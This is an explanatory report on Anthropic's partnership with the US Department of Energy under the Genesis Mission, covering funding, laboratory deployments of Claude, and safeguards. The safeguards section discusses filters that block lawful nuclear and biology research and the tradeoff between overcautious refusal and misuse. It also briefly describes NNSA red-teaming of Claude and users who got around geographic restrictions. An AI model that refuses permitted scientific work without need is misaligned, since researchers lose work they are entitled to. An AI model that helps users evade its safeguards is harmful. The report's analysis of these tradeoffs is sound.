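# Anthropic's Genesis Mission Partnership with the US Department of Energy

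## What the Genesis Mission is and how companies take part

On 18 December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced a multi-year partnership with the US Department of Energy (DOE) under the Genesis Mission. This federal programme aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Anthropic seeks to give researchers at the department's 17 national laboratories access to Claude and to engineers who build tools around it. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and in October 2026 Anthropic pledged $150 million to the Mission.

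### The department and its laboratories

DOE spends more on basic science and nuclear weapons than its name suggests. Its national laboratories are large research centres, most of them run by contractors for the government. The oldest date back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The laboratories house machines that few universities could pay for, such as supercomputers, X-ray sources and particle accelerators. Much of the civilian research depends on DOE's Office of Science and its budget of about $8.2 billion a year. According to DOE's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*, the office supports over 22,000 researchers at the laboratories and at more than 300 other institutions.

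The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of DOE, handles the department's weapons work. It maintains the nuclear stockpile and tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Three of the 17 laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) are NNSA laboratories. NNSA has a much larger budget than the Office of Science. A House spending bill of May 2026 proposed $27 billion for NNSA and $8.5 billion for the Office of Science, according to the American Institute of Physics's *The week of May 18, 2026* (2026).

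The Genesis Mission covers both civilian and nuclear security research. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists research challenges that include cancer, the power grid, faster design and certification of nuclear weapon components, new materials for the weapons complex, and methods for tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source. A company can join the Mission without working on the nuclear security projects.

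### The executive order of November 2025

President Trump created the Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), likens the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Mission's stated purpose is to speed up the use of AI for discoveries that bear on "pressing national challenges". The order sets no numerical target. The goal of making American research twice as productive in ten years comes from a Department of Energy (2025) press release issued the same day. The order also provides no funding, and several of its main instructions apply only "subject to available appropriations", meaning that they depend on Congress to fund them.

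The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, carries out the Mission within DOE and may delegate its daily operation to a senior political appointee. That appointee is Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, who has the title of director. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other federal agencies.

Most of the order concerns a piece of infrastructure, the American Science and Security Platform, which the Secretary must set up and operate. It has to join:

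- DOE's supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
- scientific datasets, including federal, proprietary and open ones as well as synthetic data from DOE's own computers;
- foundation models (large AI models that researchers can adapt to many tasks) for particular scientific fields;
- AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps by taking actions such as running code;
- software for prediction, simulation and design;
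- laboratories and production lines where AI directs some or all of the experiments.

The Platform is meant to work in a cycle. Federal data help train a model, an agent uses the model to propose a design or experiment, a supercomputer or robotic laboratory tests the proposal, and the results become data for the next round of training. The DOE plans to open parts of the Platform to qualified outside researchers and companies, according to its *Genesis Mission* website.

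The order sets a timetable for the Secretary, counted from the day of signing:

| Time limit | Falls on | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing, storage and networks, including those of industry partners |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models; plan how to add datasets from other agencies, universities and approved companies |
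| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to show a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the President, and every year after that |

FedScoop (2026) reported that DOE had identified 26 challenges by February 2026. The number has since risen to 33. The first new supercomputer for the Mission, Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, came online within the year.

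The order mostly leaves the rules for outside partners to the Secretary. He must draw up standard partnership agreements, including terms for sharing data and models. He must also set clear intellectual property policies for ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, and these have to cover inventions that come out of AI-directed experiments. The order itself does not settle who would own a discovery that a company's model helped to make in a DOE laboratory. For security, the Secretary must vet the Platform's users, impose "uniform and stringent" rules for access to data, and set cybersecurity standards that hold partners to the law on classified information, privacy and export control.

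### How a company joins

Twenty-four organisations had signed memorandums of understanding (MOUs) with DOE by 18 December 2025, the day of Anthropic's announcement and of a White House meeting with industry. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), some had answered a request for information, and others already had projects with DOE or its laboratories that were relevant to the Mission. A request for information is a public notice in which an agency asks who could supply something before it decides whether to buy. DOE did not specify which signatories joined which way, but Anthropic had earlier projects with the department. The signatories included chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and Anthropic's main American rivals, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

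An MOU is a signed statement that two parties intend to work together. It does not in itself oblige the department to buy anything or the company to deliver anything. Kratsios spoke of "24 new research partnerships", which somewhat overstates the commitment. In the same release, DOE referred to organisations "interested in collaborating", and OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as an agreement "to explore opportunities". Actual work requires a further agreement, such as the cooperative research and development agreement mentioned in the executive order, under which a federal laboratory and a company pursue a joint project.

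DOE added that any products for the Mission would be "architecture-agnostic" but did not define the term. In computing, it usually describes software that runs on more than one design of chip or system, so Nvidia or AMD could not supply a tool that works only on its own processors. Its meaning for a supplier of AI models is less certain, but the natural reading is that DOE wants to be able to replace one company's model with another's. Signing does not give a company an exclusive position, since four competing model developers are on the list.

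The Genesis Mission Consortium gave these loose arrangements a permanent structure. DOE launched it on 9 February 2026 as a single point of contact between the department, the laboratories, companies and universities. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), the Consortium finds partners for its members, publicises calls for funding, executes agreements and tracks how projects fare. Members run working groups on four subjects: building and validating AI models, data standards, computing, and robotics. TechWerx, an intermediary between DOE and industry run by the research institute RTI International, administers the Consortium. By July the Consortium included all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. Gil put the number of participating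 organisations at around 70 in November.

Companies can also join a team that applies for a DOE grant. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for work on 21 of the challenges, requiring large teams to include a private-sector partner and encouraging small teams to do so, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Companies mostly have supporting roles in the selected projects. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that 157 companies take part, more than any other kind of institution, but that they lead only 19 of the 278 projects, while universities lead 168 and national laboratories 87.

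The grant winners gain access to the Platform, including AI models and software that industry partners provide. A model developer that is on none of the winning teams can therefore still reach hundreds of research groups by contributing to the Platform, without a separate contract with each.

### Projects and pledges in the first year

On 10 December 2025, two weeks after the executive order, DOE announced the first awards, which totaled over $320 million and went largely to projects at the national laboratories. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) divides the work into four initiatives. The American Science Cloud hosts data and models for the Platform, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium builds models on DOE's data. The other two cover 14 projects in robotics and automated laboratories and 37 awards for preparing datasets and refining models.

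Officials announced the 278 grant projects at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Selection did not guarantee funding, since DOE could still withdraw during negotiations. The White House announced the same day that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion. That figure is hard to compare with a budget because the agencies' contributions include datasets and research facilities as well as grants, and the announcement does not separate new spending from old.

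In July the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in support through the Consortium, made up of computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. On 8 October the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 partners. Nvidia accounted for $1 billion, AMD for $500 million and OpenAI for $200 million, so the two chipmakers supplied more than three fifths of the total. The two announcements probably overlap, since together they come to $3.2 billion, but the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a fact sheet of 24 November, gives $2.5 billion for tools and computing from Consortium partners. Most of this support is in kind, and the computing credits only help science if researchers use them.

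In October, DOE also made a second round of grants, giving 12 projects a total of $159 million and adding six smaller ones, which brought the first-year cohort to 297. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses "Super Intelligence" as the administration's new name for AI, lists projects including a digital replica of a fusion device from the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems and a system from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for designing and running particle accelerators.

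### The dispute over research funds

Scientists who depend on the Office of Science have complained that much of this money was already theirs. In April 2026 the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) told members that DOE would redirect about 10% of the office's existing research budgets to the Mission, when the running costs of large facilities were already reducing the money available for grants. Applicants had six weeks to compete for short awards of $500,000 to $750,000. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, understands that DOE took the $293 million from its programme offices' research budgets, relabelled it, and made the same offices compete to get it back. The think tank IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* likewise traces most of the funding for the first awards and the grant competition to DOE's regular appropriations, with some from the tax and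 spending law of 2025.

In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Mission. DOE officials had argued in the spring that money might return to researchers through later awards, and to some extent it has, since universities lead many of the July projects. But the terms are different, because more than 5,000 submissions competed for the $293 million and a physicist or chemist whose work has no use for AI had little to apply for. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about where the money came from. Whether science has lost as a result depends on what the 297 projects produce, and most of them are only months old.

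Gil told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, that the Mission was "limited by funding". For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office and proposed cutting the Office of Science by 15%. Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion. A Senate draft of November 2026 would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. The department is currently operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil also told Axios, in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that he wants Congress to write the Mission into law. It now rests on an executive order, which a later president could revoke.

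## What Anthropic offered the national laboratories

Anthropic announced the partnership in a short post, *Working with the US Department of Energy to unlock the next era of scientific discovery* (2025). The post contains few firm commitments and mostly describes what the company hopes to do or what it believes Claude could do for science.

### The announcement of December 2025

Anthropic described only a few things as already done. It had a multi-year partnership with DOE, and its head of government affairs for North America had attended that day's launch event at the White House. It also named two past projects: a filter it developed with NNSA for conversations about nuclear subjects, and the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

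Anthropic worded its offer tentatively. It "seeks to provide" DOE researchers with access to Claude and to a team of its engineers. It "aspires to expand existing arrangements" with the department, and it mentions "potential future arrangements" as the partnership's next stage. This caution fits the memorandum Anthropic had signed. Some press coverage left it out. Two weeks later, Jamison (2026) wrote in *The Genesis Mission* that Anthropic "provides AI tools and technical expertise", as if delivery had begun under the new partnership.

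Other sentences describe what Claude "can" do, such as speed up permit reviews or support drug discovery. The claim that Claude "has the capacity to access fifty years of DOE research" is the easiest to misread. A model can search an archive only after the archive's owner has given permission and someone has connected the model to it. Anthropic did not write that DOE had opened its archives to Claude, and much of the laboratories' work since the 1970s is classified or otherwise restricted.

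Anthropic's December announcement lacks the details an outsider would need to check later whether the company kept its word. It includes no sum of money, contract, measure of success, or timetable beyond "multi-year". It also does not specify which versions of Claude the researchers would get, or at what security level, which determines the data they may use with it. Such gaps are normal in an announcement that accompanies a memorandum.

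Anthropic was clearer about what it hoped to gain. It expects the work to show how AI and human researchers can cooperate, and expects to use those lessons in developing its tools. The laboratories employ thousands of specialists who can tell when an answer in their field is wrong, and whom a model developer cannot easily find elsewhere.

### Earlier work with the laboratories

The relationship began with nuclear security. In April 2024 Anthropic became, by its own account, the first developer of leading AI models to work with NNSA and the national laboratories to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. The aim was to find out how language models might add to nuclear risks or help reduce them.

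Anthropic next offered the laboratories a model for general science, at the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam in February 2025, where scientists tried competing companies' models on research problems from their own fields. Anthropic entered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week. The scientists were to use it for each stage of a project: understanding the problem, searching the literature, forming hypotheses, planning experiments, writing code and analysing results. According to OpenAI, which also took part, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories judged the models' responses and gave structured feedback.

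Problems from a scientist's own work test a model more realistically than exam questions do, and the scientist is well placed to spot mistakes that look plausible. But the session mainly produces expert impressions, and it cannot show whether a six-month experiment would support a model's hypothesis. Anthropic published its post before the event, so the post contains no results.

The largest deployment followed in July 2025, when Lawrence Livermore made Claude available to its entire staff of about 10,000. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise use* (2025) mentions a pilot programme before the expansion and an innovation day in March, where about 3,200 scientists and operational staff saw what Claude could do. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 used Claude regularly, or for what.

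The Livermore staff received Claude for Enterprise, a version for large organisations with access controls and activity logs. Anthropic wrote that it could take in hundreds of documents, or a program of more than 100,000 lines, in a single query, and described teams sharing insights across projects "potentially spanning classified and unclassified" work. *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab*, an independent report by FedScoop, gives a narrower account. It says Livermore would eventually get a version for unclassified data that needs a high level of protection, but that this service was still awaiting government approval.

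Idaho National Laboratory, DOE's main centre for nuclear energy research, started on a smaller scale. In February 2026, FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported, based on federal inventories of AI use, that Idaho was piloting Claude for coding and other tasks. The article gives no user numbers or results, and it appeared on the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads several Genesis projects, but Jamison's descriptions of them do not mention Claude.

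### How the tools would work together

At Livermore, Anthropic mostly supplied a finished product. It went further in December, offering to have its engineers build three kinds of tools for particular laboratories.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that connects a model to something outside it, such as a database or a microscope. It gives the model a list of permitted operations, for example "search the archive" or "fetch this report". The model sends a request in a standard format, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

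A Claude Skill is a package of instructions and files that Claude loads when a task requires particular expertise. It might contain a laboratory's procedure for analysing one type of sample and a short program for the calculations. Claude can use a Skill without being retrained.

An AI agent chooses an action, looks at the result and decides what to do next. It acts through MCP servers and follows Skills, which contain the laboratory's instructions for how to do the job.

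In a hypothetical example, a scientist is studying Hastelloy N, a nickel alloy for molten-salt reactors. She finds that the salt corrodes the metal by 20 micrometres per year at 700°C, and she wants to compare this with decades of DOE reports.

| Part | What goes in | What it does | What comes out | Where an error could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Advice from the laboratory's scientists; details of its archive | Build and test the tools in advance | A working server, Skill and agent | They connect an incomplete archive |
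| Access to Claude | The scientist's question and data file | Works out what a fair comparison requires | A plan for the search | The scientist forgets to mention the purity of the salt |
| MCP server | A search request from Claude | Checks the scientist's permissions and searches the archive | The text of matching reports | The search misses reports that use the alloy's older name, INOR-8 |
| Claude Skill | The laboratory's written method | Tells Claude which tests are comparable and which units to use | Rules for the comparison | A faulty rule spoils every comparison in the same way |
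| Agent | The plan, the reports and the rules | Extracts the old values, runs code to convert them, and searches again if it finds too few | A table of values with page references, and a draft conclusion | An early mistake affects all later steps |

Suppose a report from the 1970s gives a rate of 1.0 mil per year. A mil is a thousandth of an inch, or 25.4 micrometres, so the old result is close to the new one. If the agent overlooks the unit, it compares 20 with 1 and concludes that the new sample corrodes 20 times as fast. If the text-recognition software lost the decimal point, 1.0 mil becomes 10 mils, or 254 micrometres, and the new sample seems to last more than twelve times as long.

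The scientist can catch both mistakes by opening the page the agent cites. A missing report is harder to notice because the table contains no reference to it. Someone who knows the alloy's history has to ask why the early tests are absent. The engineers could then add the older name to the Skill to help later users.

Without a connection to an archive, Claude would have to answer from its training and might describe a report that does not exist. For this task, the connection therefore matters at least as much as access to the model.

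The tools also differ in how closely they tie a laboratory to Anthropic. The company published MCP as an open standard in 2024, and competing models can use the same servers. A Skill consists largely of written instructions, which a laboratory could adapt for another model. An agent would need more testing after a switch, since two models can behave differently given the same instructions.

### Three fields of research

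Anthropic chose energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity as the fields for the partnership. The documented uses of Claude cover parts of each field, but the accounts are mostly lists of tasks.

In energy, Anthropic put permitting first. Before a company builds a power line or a plant, officials may have to review thousands of pages on its likely effects. A model could find relevant passages in earlier reviews or check an application for gaps, though officials would still be responsible for the decision. Jamison says Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing AI to speed up environmental permitting, but does not connect that work with Claude.

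Anthropic's second aim in energy was research "at the frontier of nuclear technology". Idaho was the obvious laboratory for this, but the coding help in its pilot could serve almost any project there. Livermore is a closer match. In 2022 its scientists achieved fusion ignition, meaning that a fusion reaction released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel. Anthropic listed fusion research among the work that Claude supports at the laboratory, along with analyzing 3D printing data to speed up materials discovery. It did not describe a particular experiment or compare results with and without Claude.

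For the life sciences, Anthropic proposed early-warning systems for pandemics, detection of biological threats and faster drug development. It reported that Claude helps teams at Livermore process large sets of simulation data for biosecurity research. It said Claude also supports emergency response teams that analyse data from the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center, which predicts how hazardous material spreads through the air. Anthropic did not say how much sooner forecasts arrive or how often they are wrong, which are the figures that would be useful to an emergency service.

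Scientific productivity is the broadest of the three and the closest to the Genesis Mission's goal. Anthropic hopes that Claude will suggest new ideas to test and find patterns in old data that people have missed. The reported uses at Livermore are more ordinary: improving code for supercomputers, writing documentation and reducing routine work. Most of the early benefit may well come from these uses, because a scientist can check a piece of code within minutes, while a new hypothesis may need months of experiments. But Anthropic did not publish the hours saved at Livermore, and time saved on paperwork is at best an indirect sign of more discoveries.

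### The $150 million pledge

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission in a post titled *Building on our commitment to American scientific discovery*. The December announcement had specified neither an amount nor a period. Unlike in a normal government contract, Anthropic is contributing money to the programme and DOE is not buying anything.

In addition to the 17 laboratories, Anthropic will offer Claude to more than 15 federal agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health, according to Eastmoney's Chinese news item *Anthropic将向15个以上美国联邦机构开放Claude* (2026). Genesis projects will receive access to Claude and to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic also plans to provide training and to give several hundred projects credits for its API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model.

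If Anthropic spread all $150 million evenly over 300 projects, each would receive $500,000 over three years, or about $167,000 a year. Dividing by the Mission's 297 first-year projects gives almost the same result, though Anthropic may have a different set in mind. The average must be lower, because the $150 million also has to cover the agencies' access and the training. If those took half, each project would receive an average of $250,000 over the three years.

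The credits can only pay for the use of Claude. A grant of $500,000 in credits has the same dollar value as the smallest of DOE's short Genesis awards, but a team can use such an award to pay a doctoral student or buy a detector. Credits are worth their full value to a group that would otherwise have bought the same amount of computing from Anthropic, but little to one with too few staff to use them. The pledge probably also costs Anthropic less than $150 million, if the company counts credits at the price customers pay rather than at what it spends to run the model.

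Some of the researchers could already get help from Anthropic outside the Genesis Mission. In August 2026 the company offered scientists around the world 10,000 one-year subscriptions, free or at a discount. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), its separate programme of free research credits had largely supported biology until then, and the company now wanted to include other fields. The Genesis pledge lasts longer and is linked to federal projects.

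### The offers from OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's two main rivals, Google and OpenAI, made similar pledges on the same day. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) puts Google's pledge at $150 million, the same as Anthropic's and less than OpenAI's $200 million. Anthropic's pledge is about 6% of the total from all partners. The three companies' earlier contributions to the laboratories differ more than their pledges do.

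| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of October 2026 | $150 million | $200 million | $150 million |
| Access for laboratory staff | Claude for about 10,000 people at Livermore | Models on a supercomputer that three NNSA laboratories share | Gemini for tens of thousands of laboratory users, for one year |
| Special tools or projects | Engineers to build agents, MCP servers and Skills | Tests of how scientists can use AI safely in biology laboratories | Models for proteins, genomes, weather and algorithm design |

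OpenAI's December 2025 memorandum was as loose as Anthropic's terms, but OpenAI had already installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Livermore's scientists therefore have access to both companies' models and can compare them.

Google was the most specific about its products. In July 2026 it committed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text companies use to measure model usage. *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026) lists the tools that DOE's grant winners would receive, including AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, and AlphaEvolve, an agent that designs algorithms. Anthropic's offer depends more on adapting one general model to each laboratory, and therefore on how many engineers Anthropic sends and how long they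 stay. In December, Anthropic did not say how many it would send or for how long.

Kohli and Narain also reported that researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies connected Gemini to their microscopes and cut calibration time from over 90 minutes to about 13, and the manual steps needed to focus an image from as many as 50 to two. The figures come from a Google blog post and concern one task at one laboratory. But they include measurements from before and after the change, unlike Anthropic's account of Livermore, and another laboratory with similar microscopes could try to reproduce them.

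## Which safeguards apply to the laboratories' use of Claude

Anthropic announced no safeguards for the partnership itself. Its December 2025 post contains no rules on what data researchers may give Claude or which projects are off limits. Anthropic mentioned only one safeguard, the nuclear risk classifier, which is a filter for nuclear conversations that it had already built with NNSA.

The $150 million pledge does not appear to have added any safeguards. Anthropic's summary of the pledge gives only the amount, the period and the purpose, and Wilkinson reported no conditions on how researchers may use the partners' tools. Under the official rules of its AI for Science programme, however, Anthropic puts applications for free credits through a biosecurity assessment to screen out research that could speed up harmful uses.

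The laboratories therefore depend on general protections: the filters Anthropic applies to Claude, the rules it sets for all customers, and federal security standards. The executive order also requires DOE to vet the users of its own Platform.

### The nuclear risk classifier

The classifier grew out of tests that NNSA began in a Top Secret environment in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meaning that experts attacked the models to find their weaknesses. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much sensitive nuclear information the models had.

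A company cannot do this testing alone because judging whether a reply would help someone build a nuclear bomb requires knowing how such bombs work, and much of that knowledge is classified. Without it, Anthropic's staff might mistake a dangerous reply for textbook physics. NNSA has the experts, but it does not see what people ask Claude, and Anthropic has to protect its users' data.

Anthropic described how the two sides got around this:

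1. After a year of red teaming, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. The company could learn what to look for without seeing the classified knowledge behind it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which works much like the spam filter in an email inbox.
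3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Because Anthropic invented the prompts, it did not have to show NNSA any real conversations.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the cycle.

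In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These rates imply that worrying prompts made up about 73% of the test. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed worrying prompt. The misses came to 5.2% of the worrying prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. Out of 300 prompts, that would be about 220 worrying and 80 harmless ones, with about 11 misses.

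Zero false alarms in 80 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes in 80 of them about 45% of the time. A 1% false alarm rate would be high in practice because dangerous conversations are rare. If people had a million harmless conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and 100 dangerous ones, the filter would flag 10,000 harmless conversations and about 95 dangerous ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

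The test may also have been too easy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If Anthropic used some of the same prompts for both, the classifier would probably score lower on new ones.

By August 2025, Anthropic was experimentally running the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, which has more context because it summarises many flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a fairer test than the synthetic one, but the red teamers wrote deliberately worrying prompts,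 and someone with a real plan would be more likely to disguise it.

Anthropic did not publish error rates for real traffic. Reviewing a sample of the flagged conversations and a sample of the rest would give an estimate of the false alarm rate. The detection rate is much harder to estimate, since nobody has a list of the dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

Accounts also differ on what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. Anthropic wrote that the classifier monitors traffic and helps to identify misuse, while Salem (2025) wrote in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* that Anthropic was developing a way to block worrying conversations. The difference matters to a laboratory because scientists may never notice monitoring but have to stop work if they are blocked.

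Claude has other protections of this kind besides the classifier. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. These include measures to stop the model from helping with certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Rules for government customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who uses Claude, including through a cloud provider. It does not exclude customers by industry, so a weapons laboratory may be a customer. But as it stood in November 2026, the policy would rule out much of what a weapons laboratory does. Users may not design, produce or test nuclear weapons, or develop technology critical to them, "such as fissile material production, enrichment, or device design". This seems to forbid one of the Genesis Mission's research challenges, which is to speed up the design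 and certification of nuclear weapon components. The mention of enrichment is less clear, because most power reactors also run on enriched uranium. Although the ban concerns weapons, a cautious reader at a civilian laboratory might wonder whether fuel research is allowed.

The policy bans work to make a biological agent more lethal, more transmissible, or harder to detect or treat. This could also affect defensive research, because a scientist who wants to know whether a new sensor would miss an altered pathogen has to consider what alterations would hide it.

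The surveillance rules prohibit tracking people's location, communications or associations without their consent. These rules matter less to most laboratories, but a non-proliferation analyst who used Claude to track a suspected smuggler could break them.

Anthropic's rules for equipment that can hurt people are also directly relevant to the Mission's plans for robotic laboratories. If Claude controls hazardous lasers, radiation sources or chemicals without a human approving each step, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment itself must enforce limits on things like temperature, pressure and dose, whatever the model's output. Automated instruments that handle harmless materials in a closed housing are exempt.

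Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and the remaining safeguards adequately limit the harm. Anthropic described the first such exceptions, for a few agencies, in June 2024. They permitted legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to uncover sabotage campaigns or give early warning of military activity, but Anthropic kept its ban on the design and use of weapons for these agencies. The current policy does not rule out exceptions for weapons work, so Anthropic could in principle agree to one.

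The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. Its High level is for unclassified data whose loss or theft could do severe harm. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, described Claude for Government as supporting work at this level. The product became generally available on 30 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). Agencies can also use Claude at FedRAMP High through the cloud services of Amazon and Google.

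Claude Enterprise, the product that Livermore gave its staff in 2025, is still going through approval for the lower Moderate level. Livermore was waiting for a High version at the time, and it is unclear whether its staff have since switched. FedRAMP also does not cover what Claude writes, so even a system that is well protected against theft could give a dangerous answer.

| Safeguard | Does it cover DOE laboratories? | What is unclear |
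|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Yes, by default | Whether a contract changes the rules for any laboratory |
| Government exceptions | Not known | Whether any laboratory has asked for one |
| FedRAMP High | Likely, for sensitive unclassified work | Which version of Claude each laboratory uses |
| Nuclear risk classifier | Likely, for some conversations | Whether Anthropic runs it on the government versions |

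### When a filter stops a lawful scientist

A filter relies mainly on the text of a conversation, and a scientist may write the same text as a criminal. Axios noted that AI companies struggle to tell a nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. An engineer who designs reactor fuel, for example, has good reason to ask about enrichment. A filter that is too strict deprives her of a useful tool, but loosening it too far lets through the same question from a would-be bomb-maker.

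It is not clear that Anthropic built the nuclear classifier with specialists at the national laboratories in mind. Anthropic gave nuclear engineering coursework as an example of what an overcautious system might refuse, but a student's questions are easier to recognise as harmless than those of a specialist at Idaho or Los Alamos. The problem is harder for scientists who maintain the nuclear stockpile, because their ordinary work is about weapons and even a classifier that worked perfectly would flag it. Much of that work takes place on classified systems, where Anthropic may use different filters or none.

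More has been published about the same conflict in biology. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the company preferred a very broad filter to delaying the release by weeks or months. Requests that trigger the filter go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

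Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones, a band it calls a safety margin. In August 2026 it narrowed the margin by rewriting the filter's rules with advice from experts and retraining it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped doctors and people with everyday questions, such as how to read a laboratory result. Fable 5 continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

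Better filters cannot remove this problem entirely, because some good research requires dangerous steps. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, for which scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. It also mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

Most of the life-science work that Anthropic proposed in December falls within the subjects that Fable 5 blocked eight months later. A Genesis team in biology could still spend its credits on Opus, but that is a weaker model than a materials science team could use.

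Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic gives verified professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology filters. In late August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was setting up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists in partnership with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic says participants in a similar programme it runs for cybersecurity generally have to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. A laboratory with sensitive data might find this condition hard to accept, though some organisations are exempt.

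Checking identities makes sense because context often shows more than the wording of a question. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes how Anthropic cut off several users who had got around its geographic restrictions and taken steps to hide the purpose of their work, although it did not know what they intended. A scientist with a verified account at a national laboratory is in the opposite position, but she could still misuse the model, so some monitoring would have to remain.

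There is no public information on how many people Anthropic has enrolled, whether any of them work at a national laboratory, or what part the government has in choosing them. Anthropic's usage policy lists the biology and cybersecurity programmes as examples but does not mention one for nuclear research, so reactor physicists may have no equivalent way to apply, even though nuclear technology is one of the partnership's main subjects.

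### Checking and enforcing the safeguards

Anthropic hopes its work with NNSA will serve as a "blueprint" for other developers, and planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. There is a good case for this, because the method let each side keep its secrets and NNSA can give its indicators to OpenAI or Google as easily as to Anthropic. The project also survived a change of government. It began under President Biden, and in late 2024 Axios was unsure whether such testing would continue under President Trump, but Anthropic and NNSA finished the classifier in 2025.

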